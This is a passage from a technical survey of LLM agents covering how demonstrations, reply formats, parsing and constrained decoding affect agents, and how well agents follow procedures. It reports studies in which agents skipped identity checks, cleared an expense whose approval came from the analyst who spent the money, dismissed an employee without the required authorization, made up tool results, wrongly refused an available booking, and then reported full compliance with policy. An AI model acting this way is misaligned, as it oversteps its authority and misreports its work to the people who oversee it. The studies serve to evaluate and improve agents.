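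### Where demonstrations still help

Demonstrations seem most useful when they supply something the request leaves out. In the Google Slides study, Xing and colleagues used 43 vague requests, such as making a slide look more professional, and 42 precise ones. Each demonstration was a recording of the clicks and keystrokes needed for the same task. Claude Sonnet 4 read it, then wrote a complete plan without a ReAct loop. The researchers ran every task three times in each format and counted it as solved if at least two runs succeeded.

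| Demonstration | Vague requests solved (%) |
|---|---|
| None | 76.7 |
| Flat list of actions | 86.0 |
| Flat list with a type label on each action | 86.0 |
| Actions grouped under named subgoals | 90.7 |
| Grouped, with conditions and parameters added | 90.7 |

On the precise requests, no format made a real difference, and all scores were between 85.7% and 88.1%. This makes sense if the demonstration mainly clarifies what the user meant and which route through the software to take.

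Xing and colleagues recommend grouping actions into subgoals, but their evidence is weaker than the percentages make it look. Grouped demonstrations beat no demonstration on six vague tasks and lost on none, but the flat list solved the same six. The whole difference between flat and grouped comes from two other requests, one to make a slide's title and subtitle consistent and one to make it look professional. The model solved both without any demonstration, and the flat list caused it to fail. In the first case, the list mixed title steps with subtitle steps, and the model confused them. Grouping thus avoided some of the harm caused by a badly organised demonstration. Across all 85 tasks, grouped demonstrations won three and lost one against flat lists, which is far too few to be sure of an advantage.

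In *Few-Shot Demonstrations Elicit the Use of In-Context World Representations in LLMs*, Matsutani, Kojima and colleagues (2026) give stronger evidence that models can take something general from demonstrations. They arranged the names of fruits on a grid that the model never saw. The model read a list of fruits visited on a random walk through the grid, then a few pairs showing a move two steps to the right, and had to make that move from a new fruit. Each demonstration was a complete problem of this kind with the fruits in different positions, so copying its answer would not help.

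Three Qwen models became more accurate with more demonstrations on all five grid shapes tested, but the gains levelled off towards 32 demonstrations. Demonstrations helped even when their grid had a different shape from the one in the question.

Matsutani and colleagues also trained a simple classifier to identify which fruits were neighbours from the models' internal states. It did equally well however many demonstrations the prompt contained, so the model had worked out the map either way. When the researchers erased the map from those states, predictions worsened more in prompts with demonstrations than in prompts without. The demonstrations seem to have taught the model to use information it already had. This is hard to reconcile with the view that models only ever adapt the nearest example, although the researchers acknowledge that some of the improvement comes from shortcuts, such as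 eliminating candidate answers.

Demonstrations from other "worlds" also improved results on web tasks involving websites that did not appear in the demonstrations, and on legal moves in the board game Othello. They improved scores on the ARC-AGI grid puzzles too, but that gain is harder to interpret. The researchers scored the puzzles by the share of correct cells, and copying the input grid unchanged already gets more than half the cells right.

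With a recent and much stronger model, the benefit is less obvious. In *JustRUA*, Wang, Dang and colleagues (2026) had GPT-6 Astra control a simulated two-armed robot on 42 tasks. Before each task, the model could see one successful attempt at the same task, either as 16 images or as a text record of positions and commands. Its instructions were to follow the order and geometry of the attempt without copying the coordinates. Over 111 episodes, it scored 38.0 out of 100 without a demonstration, 39.9 with images and 35.2 with text. The researchers don't regard either difference as clear.

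The demonstrations did change the robot's behavior. In a review of 42 episodes per condition, it passed objects from one arm to the other by way of the table 15 times with images and 13 times with text, up from 9. It dropped fewer objects (20 with images and 17 with text, down from 26), and its arms stopped colliding. But it closed its gripper on nothing slightly more often, and each episode cost more.

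One task required the robot to flip a tile and push it into a row, which involved passing the tile from one arm to the other. The model never made this handover without a demonstration but did with either one, even though the text version showed it only as coordinates where one hand opened and the other later closed. Both times, the model left out the last demonstrated step, which was to hold the tile upright while pushing it into place. It knocked over the row and scored zero.

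## The written form of the reply and the habits learned in training

The demonstrations in a text-based ReAct agent have to show the model both what to do and how to write a reply that a program can read. Each reply must contain one thought, one action, and arguments the program can parse, and it must stop before the observation. Developers still write these rules into prompts. The prompt in *DeReAct* (2026), which tests agents on software and general-assistant tasks, requires exactly one thought and one action per reply and forbids planning several steps ahead.

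### How a reply breaks the loop

Suppose an agent has to find out in which country the architect of the (invented) Tellmark Theatre was born. It has the `search` and `finish` commands from the original ReAct experiments, and the model writes all of this as a single reply:

```
Thought: I need to find out who designed the Tellmark Theatre.
Action: search[Tellmark Theatre]
Observation: Edda Lorenz designed the Tellmark Theatre in 1908.
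Thought: Now I need to find out where Lorenz was born.
Action: search[Edda Lorenz
Lorenz was born in Vienna, so the answer is Austria.
```

The model invented the observation before any search had run. It also wrote two actions, the second of which depends on the invented observation and lacks its closing bracket. Finally, it answered in ordinary prose without using `finish`.

The outcome depends on how the program parses the reply. If it executes the first action and discards everything after it, the run recovers completely. If it looks for the last action, it finds an unclosed bracket and reports an error. If it takes the closing sentence as the answer, the user gets a confident reply that is not based on any search.

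The choice of parsing rule can greatly affect measured accuracy even without tools. In *Inference for Reasoning Models*, Luv Verma (2026) had Qwen3-8B answer 1,319 school mathematics problems once each, then scored the same text with three rules for finding the final number. Accuracy ranged from 54.6% to 90.4%.

A stop word normally prevents the model from inventing observations, but only if the program detects it in the model's output. In the failure-analysis agent at Infineon, Mixtral handled LangChain's standard ReAct prompt correctly, while the Llama 3 models kept generating past the word "Observation". Dobrovsky and colleagues suspect the cause is a difference in how the models split text into tokens. The same word can correspond to different tokens in different models, or depending on whether it follows a space or a line break, so a check for one token sequence can miss the others.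 The team wrote a variant of the prompt with "Response" in place of "Observation" and had the program switch stop words to suit the model.

Replies can also be cut off early, because programs usually limit the number of tokens. When Luv Verma ran Qwen3-8B with its reasoning mode on and a limit of 256 tokens, the model used all of them on reasoning and never reached an answer. An agent with the same limit would write a long thought and no action, and might appear to have ignored the format.

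A missing action is easy to notice in a text format. But with native tool calling, a reply without a call usually means that the agent has finished. *MCP-AgentBench* (2025), a benchmark of agents with real tools, ends a run when it receives such a reply. "I will look up the architect now" would then count as a final answer, although the model has only announced its next step.

### Checking and repairing replies

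Some developers have the program check every reply and request a new one if the format is wrong. Valente (2026), in *Understanding the Architecture of Coding Agents*, describes Ark, a small coding agent built for research and teaching. Its prompt requires a thought, an action and the action's input, and forbids observations. Models still sometimes left out the action, added an observation or answered in free prose, so Ark checks each reply. If one is invalid, Ark tells the model so in a short message that restates the three fields and repeats the ban on observations. The model gets one chance to correct itself, and a second invalid reply ends the run.

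Ark fixes another kind of error without going back to the model. The agent delivers its code changes as a patch, a text file that lists which lines to remove and add. Models often got the change right but gave the wrong line counts in the patch's header, which is enough for the standard tools to reject it. Ark recalculates the counts, which is safe because they follow from the rest of the patch. A missing action can't be worked out from the rest of the reply, so the program has to ask the model again.

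Dobrovsky and colleagues also use retries, but to correct arguments. If a database query has invalid syntax, the program returns the error and the original prompt to the model, up to twice.

Valente does not report how often Ark's replies needed repair, but the choice of model mattered. Two open Qwen models were poor at following the protocol and writing usable patches, so Valente replaced them with GPT-5.4-mini, which was more stable. With that model and these checks, Ark solved eight of ten small programming tasks, so a text format can still work with a recent model.

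### Trained habits against the prompted format

The main explanation for these failures is that the model has already learned a different format. Developers now train models on conversations and tool calls in a fixed template, with specific markers for starting a call and ending a turn. A prompt that specifies "Action:" and square brackets has to outweigh this training wherever the two differ. In 2022, PaLM had much less training that could conflict with the prompt, since it had mostly learned to continue text.

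In the ALFWorld experiments, Verma and colleagues found that all three sizes of Claude 3 succeeded in 0% of games with the original ReAct prompt. The models failed to write commands that the game could read, even though each prompt contained two complete, correctly written games. The researchers then added an instruction to give one action at a time, be concise and always start with the action. They included "pick up apple" as an example of a correct reply and "I want to pick up the apple" as an incorrect one, which suggests that the models had been writing conversational sentences.

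With this instruction, Claude 3 Opus reached a 56.6% success rate. Sonnet, the middle-sized model, also improved, but Haiku, the smallest, still produced no valid commands. The same instruction cut GPT-3.5-Turbo's success rate from 27.6% to about 1%, averaged over six runs of 134 games.

Verma and colleagues present the drop as further evidence that prompts are brittle but don't look for its cause. The instruction's wording may be partly responsible. In the demonstrations, the command for picking something up is "take apple 3 from garbagecan 1". The instruction's example, "Pick up apple", is much closer to the game's reply after a successful command, and the game would probably reject it. A model that took the example literally would then fail because it followed the instruction. The ban on "extra information" also conflicts with the thoughts in the demonstrations. Claude's initial score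 of zero is therefore decent evidence of a trained habit, while GPT-3.5-Turbo's collapse may only show that the instruction was bad.

The Llama 3 problem is also weak evidence for trained habits. If Dobrovsky and colleagues are right about tokenization, the model may have written exactly the word the prompt called for, and the program failed to recognise it.

Lei, Yang and colleagues (2025) made a more direct comparison in *MCPVerse*, a benchmark of 250 tasks with real tools for jobs such as looking up flights and editing files. They ran the same models with native tool calling and with a prompt that described the tools and asked for calls as a JSON list. In one setting, the model had only the tools the task required. In another, it had more than 220 tools, whose descriptions took up about 44,000 tokens.

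| Success rate (%) | Few tools, native | Few tools, prompted | Many tools, native | Many tools, prompted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 62.3 | 35.6 | 62.4 | 15.1 |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | 56.6 | 55.1 | 52.1 | 41.4 |
| Qwen3-235B (2507) | 44.8 | 49.7 | 53.2 | 38.0 |
| Qwen3-30B | 27.7 | 28.9 | 18.9 | 20.7 |
| GPT-5 | 68.1 | 68.3 | over the interface's limit | 23.4 |

Claude lost more than 25 points with few tools and 47 with many. Lei and colleagues report a hallucination rate above 70%, with the model frequently making up the tools' responses despite instructions in the prompt not to. They blame a mismatch between their prompt's template and the one Claude learned in training. This explanation fits the results well, but they tried only one prompted format, so something else about that prompt could be the cause. Running Claude with a text version of its own template would help show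 whether the mismatch is responsible.

With few tools, all nine of the other models stayed within five points of their native scores under the same prompt, and some improved. So the conflict between training and prompt can be severe, but it isn't a general property of models trained to call tools. With many tools, four of the five other models that Lei and colleagues could compare lost between 7 and 15 points. The habit of using a particular template doesn't by itself explain why those losses appear only with a long list of tools.

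*Official Agent Strategy*, an undated post on the user forum of the agent-building platform Dify, describes problems with two newer models, GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2, under the platform's ReAct setting. The user says the models often print "Action" and "Observation" text in their replies, and sometimes write an action but then give a result without calling the tool. The user wonders whether Dify's own prompt is the problem, but one complaint can't settle that or show how common the failures are.

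### Keeping to familiar tools

Training can also affect which tool an agent chooses, even when it has no trouble with the format. In *ToolAnchor*, Liu, Bi and colleagues (2026) studied Tongyi DeepResearch, an open research agent trained by reinforcement learning with a fixed set of five tools for searching, browsing, running code and reading files. They added three tools for describing an image, locating an object in it, and cropping part of it to use as a search query. They counted the agent's tool calls on 100 questions that require visual search.

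| Average calls per question | Gemini 2.5 Pro | Qwen3-30B-Instruct | Tongyi DeepResearch |
|---|---|---|---|
| Web search (old) | 7.50 | 5.14 | 24.18 |
| Other old tools, combined | 6.48 | 3.24 | 10.60 |
| Image description (new) | 1.88 | 2.37 | 1.84 |
| Object location (new) | 1.43 | 1.68 | 0.37 |
| Crop and search (new) | 1.69 | 1.02 | 0.78 |

The new tools account for 8% of Tongyi's calls, compared with 26% of Gemini's and 38% of Qwen's. Tongyi builds on a Qwen model of the same size, so the difference between the two probably comes from later training. Liu and colleagues call this tendency "behavioral inertia".

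The agent used the new tools, asking for image descriptions about as often as Gemini did, but it soon went back to its old way of working. In one run, it located a character in a green hood and searched for the cropped image, then dismissed the results as generic, returned to searching by text and gave a wrong answer.

To test whether such runs could be recovered, Liu and colleagues took 100 failed visual-search runs and had a stronger model choose a decision to change and write a new thought and action for that point. Tongyi then continued from there. Its success rate was 23% when Gemini 2.5 Pro wrote the replacement and 17% when GPT-5 did, compared with 11% when Tongyi tried again from the original context. Liu and colleagues conclude that the agent's habits were suppressing abilities it already had. That may explain part of the improvement, but some of it probably came from the stronger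 models, which contributed their own reasoning and chose where to intervene after seeing the whole failed run.

### Using the trained format

The simplest way to avoid a conflict over format is to use the format the model learned in training. *From Risk Classification to Action Plan Remediation* (2026) does this for ReAct agents built on four models, including Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT-5.1. Any visible text before a tool call counts as the thought, and the structured call is the action. The program no longer has to search prose for a command, and tool results arrive through a separate channel, so a made-up result in the model's text is less likely to be mistaken for a real one.

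This version loses some of the original structure, and how much depends on the model. *MCP-AgentBench* reports that GPT-4o could make several calls at once, while o3-mini and Claude 3.7 Sonnet tended to make one per step. Making several calls at once saves time if they are independent, but in the theatre example the second search needs a name that only the first can supply.

### Allowing only valid tokens

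Native tool calling makes well-formed arguments likely. Constrained decoding can guarantee them, by preventing the model from choosing any token that would break a schema. Li, Zhang and Lv (2026), in *Constraint Tax in Open-Weight LLMs*, trace how this works in one widely used serving program. Before generation starts, the program turns the schema into a finite-state machine, a set of states with rules for moving between them. In each state $s$, only a set $A_s$ of tokens may come next. The program sets the score of every other token to minus infinity, and the probabilities become:

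$$p_i = \begin{cases} \dfrac{e^{z_i/T}}{\sum_{j \in A_s} e^{z_j/T}} & \text{if } i \in A_s \\[2ex] 0 & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

As before, $z_i$ is the model's score for token $i$ and $T$ is the temperature. If the schema requires a closing bracket, the model can't end its reply without one, although a length limit can still cut the reply short.

In *The Format Tax* (2026), the method raised the share of replies in the requested format from 55.7% to 92.2%, while accuracy fell only slightly, from 57.3% to 55.7%. Models that could answer in any form scored 61.5%, so most of the loss came from asking for a format in the prompt rather than from the program enforcing it. *One Token Away from Collapse* (2026), which summarises the study, reports that it covered ten models and four formats, and that closed-weight models largely escaped the loss.

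Those experiments concerned how a model writes an answer, but in an agent, a constraint can change what the model does. Suppose a user asks a legal question, but the agent only has tools for weather and sport. The model's first token is "Sorry" with probability 0.7, the name of the weather tool with probability 0.2, and "None", the agreed word for declining, with probability 0.1. Without a constraint, it would decline 80% of the time. If the schema permits only tool names and "None", it rules out "Sorry" and the remaining probabilities grow in proportion. The model's scores haven't changed, but it now calls the weather tool two times out of three.

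Lee (2026), in *Repair, Not Improvement*, measured this effect in three small Qwen3 models, with up to 4 billion parameters. Each of 200 requests was paired with two lists of ten tools, only one of which contained a suitable tool. Lee compared free replies with replies limited to one of the ten names or "None", in English and Korean. The constraint improved tool selection in all six combinations of model and language. But when no tool was suitable, it clearly reduced the rate of correct refusals in four of the six, by as much as 29.5 points.

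To find out where the change came from, Lee added a third condition, in which the model could write anything but had to stop after one line. For the smallest model in English, adding the list of permitted answers to this one-line limit raised correct tool selection from 16.5% to 43.0% and lowered correct refusals from 59.0% to 35.5%. In Korean, the one-line limit lowered the same model's correct refusals by 20 points, and adding the list raised them by 19.5. Comparing only free and constrained replies would have shown almost no effect on Korean refusals, because these two changes nearly cancel out.

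Lee found that in 545 of the 698 cases where the constraint turned a wrong reply into a correct refusal, the original reply had contained no readable answer. The constraint had mostly repaired the output, and there is little sign that it improved the model's judgment. The amount of probability the constraint removed strongly predicted the loss on individual requests, but only above about 48%. A larger model that already gives most of its probability to permitted answers should therefore lose less, though Lee didn't test one.

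Constraints can do more damage if a developer applies them to the wrong part of the loop. Li and colleagues noticed that an agent in commercial use had stopped calling its tools after they enforced a JSON schema on its final reports. They then tested six open-weight models, with between 20 and 397 billion parameters, on tasks that required outside information. These models called tools in every run without the schema and in none with it. GPT-5.4-mini, the only closed model in the test, called tools in both conditions. Each model had only five rounds per condition.

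The Qwen models couldn't start a tool call because they begin one with a tag in angle brackets, while the schema required the reply to begin with a curly bracket. The program applied the schema from the first token. Requiring tool use through the programming interface made no difference, and neither did further training, since the program blocks tokens after the model has computed its scores. Li and colleagues also suggest that models may give the schema priority over acting, but the blocked tokens are enough to explain the missing calls.

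Any program that checked only the form of the replies would still have accepted them as complete. In one reply, the field for a buyer's background contained the words "Simulated Web Search Results". In others, the agent marked a search as necessary but didn't perform it. Li and colleagues solved the problem by splitting each run in two, so that the agent first uses its tools without a schema and then writes its report with the schema and without tools. Tool use rose from 0% to 100% and every report was still valid, but each run needed an extra call to the model.

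### Valid calls that are still wrong

A schema can require a customer ID to be a string of eight digits, but it can't ensure that the ID belongs to the customer the user means. The sample ID that Kong and colleagues' model copied from a tool's description would have passed such a check. In Lee's tests, the constraint allowed only valid answers, yet even the largest of the three models picked the right tool for only 72.5% of the English requests for which one was available.

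Ark's two failures were of this kind too. In one task, the agent's patch produced the wrong type of error when a customer record had no ID. In the other, it renamed a function but didn't update every file that used the old name. Both patches were valid and passed the tests the agent could see.

In the theatre example, constrained decoding would have closed the bracket after "Edda Lorenz", and the program could have run the search. But the name came from an observation the model had made up, so even a successful search might have been about the wrong person.

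## Keeping to the demonstrated or required order of steps

An agent can write every call correctly and still leave out a step or take the steps in the wrong order. These errors are harder to notice than a missing bracket because every call runs normally, so finding them requires comparing the run with the procedure.

### A demonstrated sequence of tools

In *Exploring ReAct Prompting for Task-Oriented Dialogue* (2025), Elizabeth, Veyret and colleagues built a ReAct agent that uses four tools to help tourists find and book hotels, trains and restaurants. `list_domains` returns the types of service in the database, and `list_slots` returns the searchable properties of one type, such as a hotel's area or number of stars. `db_query` runs the search, and `get_booking_reference` produces a booking reference number. For each new request, the agent had to call the first three tools in that order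 and then answer the user.

The prompt described this order in the tool descriptions and illustrated it with a demonstration conversation in which a user makes two requests. The user first asks for a three-star hotel with free wifi, and the agent calls the three tools in order. The user then adds that the hotel should be in the north, and the agent takes a shortcut by going straight to `db_query` with the extra condition. The demonstration does not include a booking.

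Elizabeth and colleagues read 50 randomly chosen conversations between the agent, running on GPT-3.5, and a simulated user. In some, the agent performed the steps exactly as demonstrated and gave a perfect answer, but in others it strayed from its instructions. The researchers don't count how often each happened. The agent did best on short, simple requests, though they suspect that even there it may only have been imitating the example.

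One of the printed conversations shows why imitation is hard to establish. A user who has been robbed asks for the police. The agent calls the three tools in order and finds a police station's record, which includes its phone number and postcode. When the user asks for those two details, the agent repeats the same query before answering. It may have been copying the demonstration, which also has a single query at that point. But the earlier record may also have dropped out of its context, making the second query necessary.

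Several of the errors involve booking, which the demonstration leaves out. The agent sometimes produced a booking reference when the user was only asking for information. In another conversation, it refused to book a restaurant table, saying it had no connection to the restaurant's booking system, although it had a booking tool.

The agent also made errors while following the demonstrated order. For a train leaving after 16:30, it correctly called `list_slots`, which returned a slot named `leaveAt`, but it didn't use the result and planned to put the time under `departure`, the slot for the station. The demonstration may have caused another error. It shows a plain query returning three hotels, but the real tool returns one result unless the agent asks for more. The agent rarely asked, and it told users that there was only one option when the database held several.

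| System | Success with simulated users (%) | Success with people (%) | Satisfaction of people (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| ReAct agent, GPT-3.5 | 28.2 | 50.5 | 65.5 |
| ReAct agent, GPT-4 | 43.6 | not tested | not tested |
| Conventional system with hand-written rules | 83.8 | 60.0 | 54.1 |

The simulation, which covered 1,000 conversations per system, probably understates the agent's ability, since the simulated user often misunderstood the agent's free-form replies and repeated its requests. The human test may overstate the agent's ability, because the twenty volunteers judged for themselves whether they had achieved their goals, and the agent was fluent and sounded confident even when it hadn't found what they wanted. The human test also included only 95 conversations per system, so the 9.5-point gap in success could easily be due to chance. Elizabeth and colleagues attribute the conventional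 system's higher success mainly to its designers' control over each step.

They also tried matching the demonstration to the user's request, so that a user looking for a train got an agent with a train example. This didn't help, as success was 22.2%, against 28.3% with one random example, over 100 conversations. The sequence of search tools is the same for trains as for hotels, so a hotel example already contains every command that a train search needs. This may explain why the result differs from the ALFWorld results of Bhambri and colleagues, where demonstrations of another task type reduced success almost to zero.

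### Rules in place of demonstrations

Larger studies of how agents follow procedures give them a written policy or manual, usually without a worked example. These studies therefore test whether an agent does what the text requires, and can't show how well it would copy a demonstration of the same steps.

τ²-bench is a benchmark in which agents serve simulated customers of an airline, a retailer and a telecom company under a written policy. A run scores 1 if the final state of the database and the agent's messages to the customer match a reference, and 0 otherwise. Sharma, Barke and Zorn (2026), in *Willful Disobedience*, present AgentPex, a tool that examines the steps as well. It has a language model, GPT-5 mini, read the agent's prompt and tool descriptions and extract rules that can be checked, such as which action must come before another. The same model then judges each trajectory against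 the rules. Sharma and colleagues applied AgentPex to 424 trajectories from Claude 3.5 Sonnet, GPT-4.1 and o4-mini, all of them now old models.

Claude had a perfect outcome score in 58 of its 140 runs, but it broke at least one procedural rule in 48 of those 58. In nearly all of these 48 runs, it broke the rule against writing to the customer and calling a tool in the same message. Claude broke this rule in 128 of the 140 runs, and only 82 runs had an imperfect score, so it must have broken the rule in at least 46 of the perfect runs.

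AgentPex found that Claude broke the rule 449 times, GPT-4.1 29 times and o4-mini never. Claude may have picked up the habit in training, since models using native tool calling often write a short visible thought just before the call, and this policy does not allow one. The rule does have a purpose, as Kong and colleagues' model showed when it looked up an account too early.

The rarer violations are more worrying. In 30 instances, Claude changed something without checking the result. In 11 instances, it did arithmetic in its reply instead of calling the calculator as the policy required. Seven times, o4-mini changed a customer's account without verifying the customer's identity; the other two models never made this error. The three models' average outcome scores were within four points of one another, so a company comparing only those scores would not have learned that o4-mini sometimes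 skipped the identity check.

### A correct result with a missing check

Sharma and colleagues work through one of Claude's airline runs in detail. In it, a customer named Sophia has seven reservations and suspects she booked some by mistake.

| What the agent did | What came back |
|---|---|
| Called `get_user_details` | A list of seven reservations |
| Called `get_reservation_details` for the reservations | Three flights on May 17 and two on May 22 |
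| Described the clashes and offered to cancel | Sophia chose reservations FDZ0T5 and HSR97W |
| Called `cancel_reservation` for each of the two | The database recorded both cancellations and refunds |
| Told Sophia that both were cancelled and that refunds would take 5 to 7 business days | The conversation ended |

τ²-bench gives this run full marks. AgentPex gives it 85 out of 100. It objects to some messages combined with tool calls, to the remark that Sophia's itinerary "now makes more sense", and to a gap between the last two rows. There the agent should have looked up the reservations again to confirm that the cancellations had gone through.

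The message to Sophia was true, but the agent had not confirmed it. If the tool had reported success without changing the database, the agent would presumably have sent the same message. If one cancellation in 200 failed this way, about 1% of customers who cancel two bookings would be told that a flight was cancelled when it wasn't, and they might not find out until the refund failed to arrive.

It's less clear that the agent broke a rule, because the second look-up comes from a plan that AgentPex has its model predict for each task. Sharma and colleagues don't list the look-up among the airline's written rules. Some of Claude's 30 skipped verifications may likewise be steps a careful agent would take but the policy never required.

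Sharma and colleagues accept that a violation can seem desirable. In one run the agent wrote that $248 + $259 = $507 without using the calculator. The sum is correct, and for a model that adds small numbers reliably, the extra call takes time without changing the result. Looking up Sophia's reservations again would also be pointless if the cancellation tool had already returned the updated record. Prompts rarely distinguish mandatory rules from advice, and Sharma and colleagues would like developers to write policies that make this distinction.

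However, outcome scores are a poor guide to which steps are unnecessary. If a simulator's tools always work and its customers are always who they claim to be, checking a cancellation or an identity never affects the final state or the score. Real tools can fail silently or return old data. A check that finds a problem once in 200 runs and prevents a $7,500 loss is worth an average of $37.50 per run. The agent usually can't tell in advance which run will have the problem.

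Audits are another reason to require the steps. A company may have to show that it verified a customer's identity before changing the account. The account's correct final state is not evidence that it did, and neither is a sum that the model calculated without leaving a record.

The AgentPex counts are only as reliable as the language model that did the judging. People reviewed 15 of its verdicts on the telecom tasks. Thirteen of those verdicts reported violations, and the reviewers judged all 13 to be real. With so few cases, the true rate of false alarms could be as high as about 20%. The other two verdicts found compliance, so we know very little about the violations the model missed. The review covered rules about the agent's replies, which are a separate category from rules about the order of steps.

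Sharma and colleagues ran the judge once per trajectory, at a temperature of 1, and did not measure how much its verdicts would change on a second run. They also warn that extracted rules can overlap, so one act can count against the agent twice. This lowers the scores but doesn't change the number of runs with at least one violation.

They also compared the judge's scores for reply rules with the τ²-bench results. A randomly chosen failed run scored lower than a randomly chosen successful one 68% of the time, compared with the 50% expected from guessing. The relationship could be this weak even if the judge is right, since an agent can follow the rules and fail, or break them and succeed.

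### Rules as constraints on the trajectory

A program can apply some rules without a judge. Anand, Chatzi and colleagues (2026), in *MANTRA*, convert written manuals into checks on the list of tool calls in a run. One of their manuals covers buying computer hardware. Before ordering anything, an employee must find out whether the item is already in the company's warehouse. For a request for a monitor that is in stock, the checks could look like this:

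| Check | What the run must satisfy |
|---|---|
| `call(check_inventory)` | The agent checks the stock at least once |
| `no_call(create_purchase_order)` | The agent never places an outside order |
| `after(assign_warehouse_picker, check_inventory)` | If the agent assigns someone to fetch the item, it has checked the stock earlier |
| `follows(assign_warehouse_picker, check_inventory)` | The agent does both, and assigns someone after checking the stock |

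The last two differ in what they demand of an agent that does nothing. Let $c_i$ be the call at position $i$ in the run. For two kinds of call, $A$ and $B$, the definitions are:

$$\text{after}(A,B):\quad \forall j\,\big(c_j = A \Rightarrow \exists\, i<j:\ c_i = B\big)$$

$$\text{follows}(A,B):\quad \exists\, i<j:\ c_i = B \,\wedge\, c_j = A$$

A run with no calls satisfies "after", because no $A$ comes too early, but it fails "follows". In Sophia's case, the agent looked up the reservations before cancelling them but not afterwards. This missing confirmation would be a failure of `follows(get_reservation_details, cancel_reservation)` for each cancelled booking.

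A language model, GPT-5.4, writes the checks, and it can misread the manual. To catch such errors, Anand and colleagues have it separately write a formal description of how the tools work and when the manual permits each one. A solver then searches for sequences of up to 16 calls that satisfy the checks but break the formal description, or that the description permits but a single check rejects. Each sequence it finds points to a mistake in either the checks or the description, and the model gets up to five rounds to repair it. Of 703 generated tasks, 285 passed this process and a final human inspection. These tasks cover six domains, including the three from τ²-bench, a manual on aircraft cabin safety and a guide to playing a doctor in a video game.

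Anand and colleagues ran six small or inexpensive models five times on every task. On the telecom tasks, five of the six passed between 40% and 57% of their runs. Across all domains, the runs failed 10,895 checks.

| Reason a check failed | Share of failed checks |
|---|---|
| A required call never occurred | 58% |
| The reference call in an ordering rule never occurred | 18% |
| The agent made a forbidden call | 20% |
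| The calls occurred in the wrong order | 2% |
| None of several permitted alternatives occurred | 1% |

Missing calls account for 76% of the failures, and wrong order for very few. Agents most often left out look-ups, such as fetching an item's details or checking the stock. Many of the forbidden calls also came from skipped look-ups. For example, the manual allows the purchase-order tool only after a look-up, and agents used it without one.

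The 76% includes calls made with the wrong arguments, so some of these agents did attempt the step. One omission can also fail several checks. An agent that skips a step can't perform it out of order, so the low figure for ordering errors doesn't show that agents are good at sequencing.

In one retail task, a customer wants to swap an item in an order that the shop can no longer change. In all five runs, Qwen3.6, with 36 billion parameters, made six look-ups and correctly changed nothing. Two models with about 8 billion parameters, Qwen3 and Gemma 4, looked up the order and immediately tried to modify it in all five runs.

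Anand and colleagues attribute much of the difference between strong and weak models to whether they read before they write. They measure this by the share of runs in which the agent changes something before looking anything up. On the airline tasks, this share was 0% for Qwen3.6 and 30% for the smaller Qwen3. But the measure doesn't capture the failure in the retail example, where both small models began with a look-up. Gemma 4 never wrote before reading on any retail task but still failed this one every time. An order's details would normally include whether it can still be changed, so these models may have had the decisive fact in their context when they went ahead.

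### Checks that ran and made no difference

Panavas, Minus and colleagues (2026), in *HANDBOOK.md*, found clearer cases of this in much stronger models. Their benchmark has 65 office tasks at ten fictional companies, in areas such as finance, insurance and human resources. The agent gets a short request, such as dealing with the day's unread email, and access to files, email, chat and other services. A company handbook of 20 to 124 pages determines what the agent may do. Each task has its own version of the handbook, with different thresholds and approvers, so a model can't rely on having seen the policy before.

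Programs, not a language model, check the results against 824 criteria, about 13 per task, and 28% of these concern things the agent must not do. One task requires the agent to add three exit interviews to a calendar of 283 events, which must then hold exactly 286.

These programs evaluate only the final state of the files and services, as τ²-bench does with its database. But the task builders often designed the tasks so that skipping a check leads to the wrong final state, for instance because an approval is invalid or a document has expired. This makes the outcome score sensitive to procedure, but only for the checks the task builders thought of. An agent that never opens a document can still pass if the document happens to be valid.

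A run passes only if it meets every criterion. In the paper's July 2026 results, Claude Fable 5 did best, passing 36.2% of runs. On Surge AI's results page for *DAYJOB* and its other benchmarks, Gemini 4 Neon, Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Opus 5.5 now share first place on HANDBOOK.md with 52.3%.

Such strict scoring makes agents look worse at individual steps than they are, because small chances of error add up over 13 criteria as they do over a long run. Allowing one missed criterion raised Claude Opus 4.8's score from 21.9% to about 46%. But according to Panavas and colleagues, the missed criterion is often a control, such as an approval or a hold, that a company could not overlook.

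In one failed run of a finance task, the handbook required a manager's approval for any item over $5,000. Opus 4.8 noticed an item of $7,500, found a message approving it, and looked up five user profiles to establish who had written the message. The author was the junior analyst who had spent the money. In its reasoning, the model first identified the account as the analyst's, then "corrected" this to the company's finance controller, and so cleared the item. It then wrote to the real controller to confirm that every item over $5,000 had documented approval. The run would have passed a rule that only required the agent to look up the author.

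In a human resources task, a vice-president emails an order to dismiss an employee immediately. The handbook allows this only with written authorization from one of two named people, and the vice-president isn't one of them. Surge AI, which produced the benchmark, reports that GPT-5.5 carried out the dismissal in all three trials it describes. The model changed the employee's status, asked IT to revoke all access and announced the departure to colleagues. In the trial with the most reasoning, it searched for the authorization, found none and proceeded anyway.

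In a third task, at a pharmacy, Gemini 3.5 Flash skipped the check. The handbook forbids sending an insurer a request based on laboratory results more than six months old. The result in the patient's folder was one day too old, and its file name included the date. The model submitted the request without opening the file.

Panavas and colleagues don't report how common each kind of failure was. They found that more reasoning raised Opus 4.8's score by three points, made no difference to GPT-5.5's and lowered GLM 5.2's by 2.7 points. In the finance task, the error arose during the extra reasoning, after the model had retrieved every fact it needed. Panavas and colleagues suspect that the handbook's influence weakens as a run goes on, and they recommend enforcing the most important rules in code outside the model.

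Nearly every failed run ended with a confident report that the agent had followed the handbook, often citing the sections it had violated. Gemini's report on the pharmacy case described its work as strictly in line with the procedure. The agent had never opened the laboratory result, but the pharmacy's manager would have to read the log of its tool calls to find that out.

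## From the thought to the action

Nothing in the ReAct loop makes a command agree with the thought before it. In the 2024 ALFWorld experiments by Verma and colleagues, the action after a thought was reportedly invalid 40% of the time for GPT-3.5-Instruct and 80% of the time for GPT-3.5-Turbo. These figures, along with the finding that placebo thoughts did not hurt GPT-4's performance, made it reasonable to doubt that thoughts control actions at all. But the figures count actions the game rejects, not actions that contradict the thought. If an agent decides to take an apple, the game will reject a wrongly worded command to take it but accept a valid command to walk to the sink, even though only the first was an attempt to act on the thought.

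Later studies test three different links in this connection more directly. Suppose a shop's agent may refund up to $50 without a manager's approval, and a customer asks for $62 back. The agent might misread the amount as $26, which is a failure between the evidence and the reasoning. It might note both figures correctly but conclude that it needs no approval, which is a failure between the reasoning and the decision. Or it might decide to ask the manager and then issue the refund anyway, which is a failure between the decision and the action. All three failures lead to the same refund, but each would need a different fix.

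### From the decision to the action

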